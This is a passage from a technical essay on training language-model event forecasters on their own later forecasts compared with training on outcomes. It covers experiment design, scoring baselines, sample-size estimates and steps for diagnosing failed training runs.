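Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model to begin with, scored 0.624 with the same tools. A bootstrapped model that scored 0.65 would look successful compared with the untrained model, but it would be worse than this simpler method.

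The advantage of using several dates over one was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed, 0.051 at 7 to 14 days, 0.035 at 3 to 7 days and 0.017 within three days. Bootstrapping should help most with early forecasts, so it has to improve on using several dates where that already gains the most. On FutureX, a second set of questions, the advantage was smaller, with scores of 0.528 and 0.540.

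One outcome can be used to score the forecasts from every date because expected scores add up across dates, even when the errors are correlated. But the 3,965 tasks contain only 1,028 separate outcomes, so the noise averages out more slowly than it would if each task had its own outcome. Later forecasts could still help reduce that noise. Ye and colleagues also leave to future work the question of how to credit September's research for improving October's forecast.

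### Better searching or better judgement?

A forecaster can improve by finding better evidence or by using evidence to estimate probabilities more accurately. To separate these two effects, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found. They then gave each set to four models that could not search and compared the resulting forecasts.

All four models forecast better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of them, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no connection to the training, so the articles were more useful in general. With the articles held fixed, the trained model did better than the untrained one by 0.058 to 0.060. It also did better by 0.035 when neither was given any articles, which suggests that part of the gain was a general correction to the model's probabilities.

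The score improved from 0.702 for the untrained model with its own articles to 0.628 for the trained model with its own. About four fifths of the improvement came from better probabilities. A bootstrapping experiment should include the same exchange of articles, because a later forecast used as a target gives the model a number to match but no direct guidance on what to search for.

### The missing comparison

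No published study appears to have compared training an event forecaster on its own later forecasts with training the same forecaster on outcomes. Maystre and colleagues made that comparison for text classification.

The nearest attempt in event forecasting is Levy's thesis, but its runs with market prices and its runs with outcomes differed in too many other ways for a clear comparison between the two. Controlled tests by Wei and colleagues suggest that written lessons from repeated forecasts help more than forecasting again. Those tests do not show whether the later probabilities would make good training targets.

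### A test with four arms

A fair test would be to train one model four times from the same starting weights, on the same resolved questions and dates, changing only the targets.

| Arm | Target for the bill's 1 September forecast | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes at every date | 1 | The method to beat |
| Next forecast only | 0.45 | Tests bootstrapping with the least weight on outcomes |
| Mixture, with lambda at 0.5 | 0.675 | Tests whether the two targets work better together |
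| Shuffled later forecasts | Another bill's October forecast | Control |

Every arm trains the last forecast toward the question's own outcome. The developer should shuffle the control's later forecasts only among questions with the same date and similar earlier forecasts. Bills forecast at 0.30 in September then keep the same average target, so the control can still learn to correct general overconfidence, but not which kinds of bill tend to have rising forecasts. If the next-forecast arm does no better than the control, the model learned nothing useful from the match between each question and its later forecast.

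Xu and colleagues also recommend comparing the trained model with an external calibrator, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities without retraining it. They cite one that outperformed fine-tuning for forecasting. The developer can fit a calibrator to the untrained model's forecasts using the same training outcomes. Since most of the measured gain in *AlphaBet* came from better probabilities, a calibrator might achieve some of it with far less computation.

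Training runs with the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute. When Turtel and colleagues trained models with different scoring rules, the models generated different numbers of tokens during training. The developer should report the tokens for each arm and include the compute used to make the targets. For a training set like *AlphaBet*'s, running every task four times to make targets would take 15,860 forecasts, about as many as in eight of its training batches.

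A test that uses only resolved questions favours training on outcomes, because bootstrapping is most attractive when outcomes are missing. A second version of the test could hide the outcomes of four fifths of the training questions. The outcome arm would train on the remaining fifth. The two bootstrapped arms would train on all the questions, but the last forecast on a question would have no target if the outcome were hidden. The developer could use the hidden outcomes afterwards to check how good the targets were.

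The test questions should open after training ends. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this for one of their question sets, finishing training by 25 August 2026 and testing on prediction markets that opened on or after 31 August. The developer should choose lambda and the stopping point using a separate set of earlier questions, and should tune each arm the same amount.

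### What to report

Evaluators should report scores separately for each range of time before the deadline. Xu and colleagues warn that pooling early and late questions can make the effects of date choice look like forecasting ability. Pooling could also hide that a bootstrapped model does better three months ahead but worse in the last week.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration, because any one of them can mislead on its own. In their example, one forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated but more useful. It also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 on the 0-to-1 scale.

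A Brier score also needs a baseline from the same questions. On the scale Ye and colleagues use for Forecast-Dojo, giving every answer equal probability scores 0.50 on a question with two possible answers and 0.875 on one with eight. A change in the mix of questions can therefore look like a change in skill. For yes-or-no questions, the base rate is a better baseline than 50%, provided the developer estimates it from earlier questions.

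The market price on the same date is a harder baseline. The trained *AlphaBet* model's log score was 0.399 worse than the market's on average, compared with 0.726 worse for the untrained model. A model that loses to the market may still contain information missing from the market price. *AIA Forecaster* tests for this by combining the model's and market's forecasts, using the weights that best predict outcomes, then scoring the combination on questions left out of the fit. On one set of markets the model's weight was 0.87, but the interval ran from 0.42 to 1.00, so the weight should be reported with an interval too.

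Confidence intervals for the score should treat each event as one unit, because forecasts of the same event, such as those made about a bill in September, October and November, share an outcome. Ye and colleagues do this with a bootstrap, a statistical method unrelated to bootstrapped targets. It repeatedly draws events at random with replacement, keeping each event's forecasts from all dates and repeated runs together, and recalculates the score each time. A comparison between two arms should use the same events for both in each draw.

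The arms should also combine repeated runs in the same way. In *AlphaBet*, an untrained model using a prompting method called BLF scored 0.671, almost the same as a model trained on one date per event. But Ye and colleagues averaged BLF's four forecasts before scoring them, while for the other methods they scored each forecast and then averaged the four scores. Averaging the forecasts first can improve the Brier score but never worsen it.

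### How many events does the test need?

Suppose the bootstrapped model is truly better by 0.02 on the 0-to-2 scale. The interval for the best *AlphaBet* model, 0.574 to 0.677, implies a standard error of about 0.026. Multiplying that by √230 gives a standard deviation across events of about 0.40.

Both arms forecast the same events, and events that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between them has a variance of

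*s*² = 2 × 0.40² × (1 − 0.8) = 0.064

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the required number of events is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.064 / 0.02² ≈ 1,250

With 640 events, the true difference would equal two standard errors, which gives only about an even chance of detecting it. If each arm forecast different events, the test would need about 6,300 per arm. The figure of 1,250 events assumes a correlation of 0.8, which the developer should check in a pilot. A correlation of 0.9 would halve the number needed. Allowing for three planned comparisons among the four arms would raise it from 1,250 to about 1,700.

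By the same calculation, a test with 230 events can reliably detect a difference of about 0.047, so a test the size of *AlphaBet*'s would probably miss an improvement of 0.02. The 0.042 difference between training on one date and training on several is also slightly below that threshold. For yes-or-no questions scored from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.02 is equivalent to 0.04 on the scale used here, so detecting it takes about a quarter as many events.

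Adding events helps more than adding dates per event. The *AlphaBet* test had 797 forecasts, but if the differences on any two dates of the same event have a correlation of 0.7, those forecasts carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. Finding more events should be possible, since *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* drew its questions from over 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Several markets on the same election or match should count as one event.

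Adding test events can't remove the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same arm differ by a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.014, even on an unlimited test set. Averaging three runs per arm reduces that to 0.008. At the scale of *AlphaBet*, where one run took about 62 hours on 136 GPUs, twelve runs would occupy the same machines for a month, so it would be more practical to start with a smaller model.

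### Later answers within one research session

A later forecast can come from further research rather than later news. Chai and colleagues built DeepForecaster, a model with 35 billion parameters that stops during its research to record its current probabilities, the evidence so far and what to look up next. It then clears its other search results and continues from that record. They trained two versions with reinforcement learning, one using PPO and the other GRPO. A language-model judge without access to the outcomes rewarded good searching and reasoning.

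The table compares the Brier scores of the first and last recorded probabilities, on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Questions | PPO, first to last | GRPO, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 to 0.160 | 0.176 to 0.183 |
| FutureX, easiest level (53) | 0.153 to 0.133 | 0.121 to 0.116 |
| Polymarket-Sim (126) | 0.177 to 0.147 | 0.187 to 0.153 |

Results improved in five of the six comparisons. A developer could therefore train the first answer of a session toward the last one, and collect both within minutes, though Chai and colleagues did not try this. In the sixth comparison, the GRPO version's average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score got worse, which is a reason to score both answers before training.

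In one case, the model was asked whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 in a given week. It found a high of $189.33 and gave a probability of 0.98. It later noticed that only prices after the prediction market was created counted, and lowered its final forecast to 0.45. The stock did not reach $188 in that period. Training the model's first forecast toward its last could teach it to check such rules sooner.

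The other question was whether a television episode would include the word "leprechaun". The model's first forecast was 0.04, but it then found that a central character was half-leprechaun and ended at 0.95. Training could at most teach the model to be less certain before it looked this up. The model also used a high Polymarket price, so its last forecast was partly the market's. A developer who wants to test the model's own research should block market prices.

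Chai and colleagues also derive an ideal reward for each stretch of research, the change it makes in the expected final result. They prove that this reward keeps the average update the same while removing the noise that later events add. The reward is the revision from TD learning, applied to the expected score instead of the probability. It could also credit September's research for improving October's forecast.

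The expected score would have to come from a calibrated source. If it were calculated from the model's own forecasts, the expected Brier score would be 0.21 for a forecast of 0.30 and 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95, so the model could earn reward just by becoming more confident.

### Diagnosing a failed run

The checks below start with faults that make the other measurements unreliable.

1. **The Brier score worsens suddenly.** Count the unusable answers. In *AlphaBet*, each one scores 2, so if 4% of answers become unusable, an average of 0.70 rises by about 0.05 even if the other forecasts are unchanged.

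2. **Early forecasts are almost as accurate as late ones, or far better than the market.** Look for later information in the documents and remembered outcomes in the weights. Fix any leak and repeat the run before interpreting other results.

3. **The model improves on the training period but not on later questions.** It has probably learned what happened in those months. Use targets from a wider range of periods.

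4. **Forecasts pile up near 0 and 1, while the most likely answer is right as often as before.** Check whether the reward divides by the standard deviation, then whether a stop-gradient is missing. Long training on outcomes can also cause this, and Lee and colleagues suggest stopping earlier.

5. **Forecasts bunch together and resolution falls.** Return to an earlier copy of the model and give outcomes more weight.

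6. **November's forecasts are right on average, but September's are too high or too low.** Compare the average target with the share of questions that resolved yes. If they differ, check how the developer chose the dates, whether questions that resolved early are missing and whether later prompts omit old evidence. If November's forecasts are off too, add outcomes for the groups with the largest errors.

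7. **One revision predicts the next.** Measure the noise between repeated runs, then check whether the loss or the prompt ties the later forecast to the earlier one.

8. **The probabilities pass these checks, but the score has not improved.** Exchange the saved articles between the trained and untrained models. Training may have made the searches worse. Ye and colleagues also trained a model with a method called OpenForecaster, which supplies the articles in advance. It then made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model, and its Brier score was 0.765, compared with 0.731.

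9. **The bootstrapped model does no better than the shuffled control.** Score the later forecasts themselves. If they are barely more accurate than the earlier ones, space the dates further apart or improve the search tool. If they are clearly more accurate and the control still does as well, the earlier evidence probably doesn't indicate which forecasts will rise, and training on outcomes at every date is the simpler choice.
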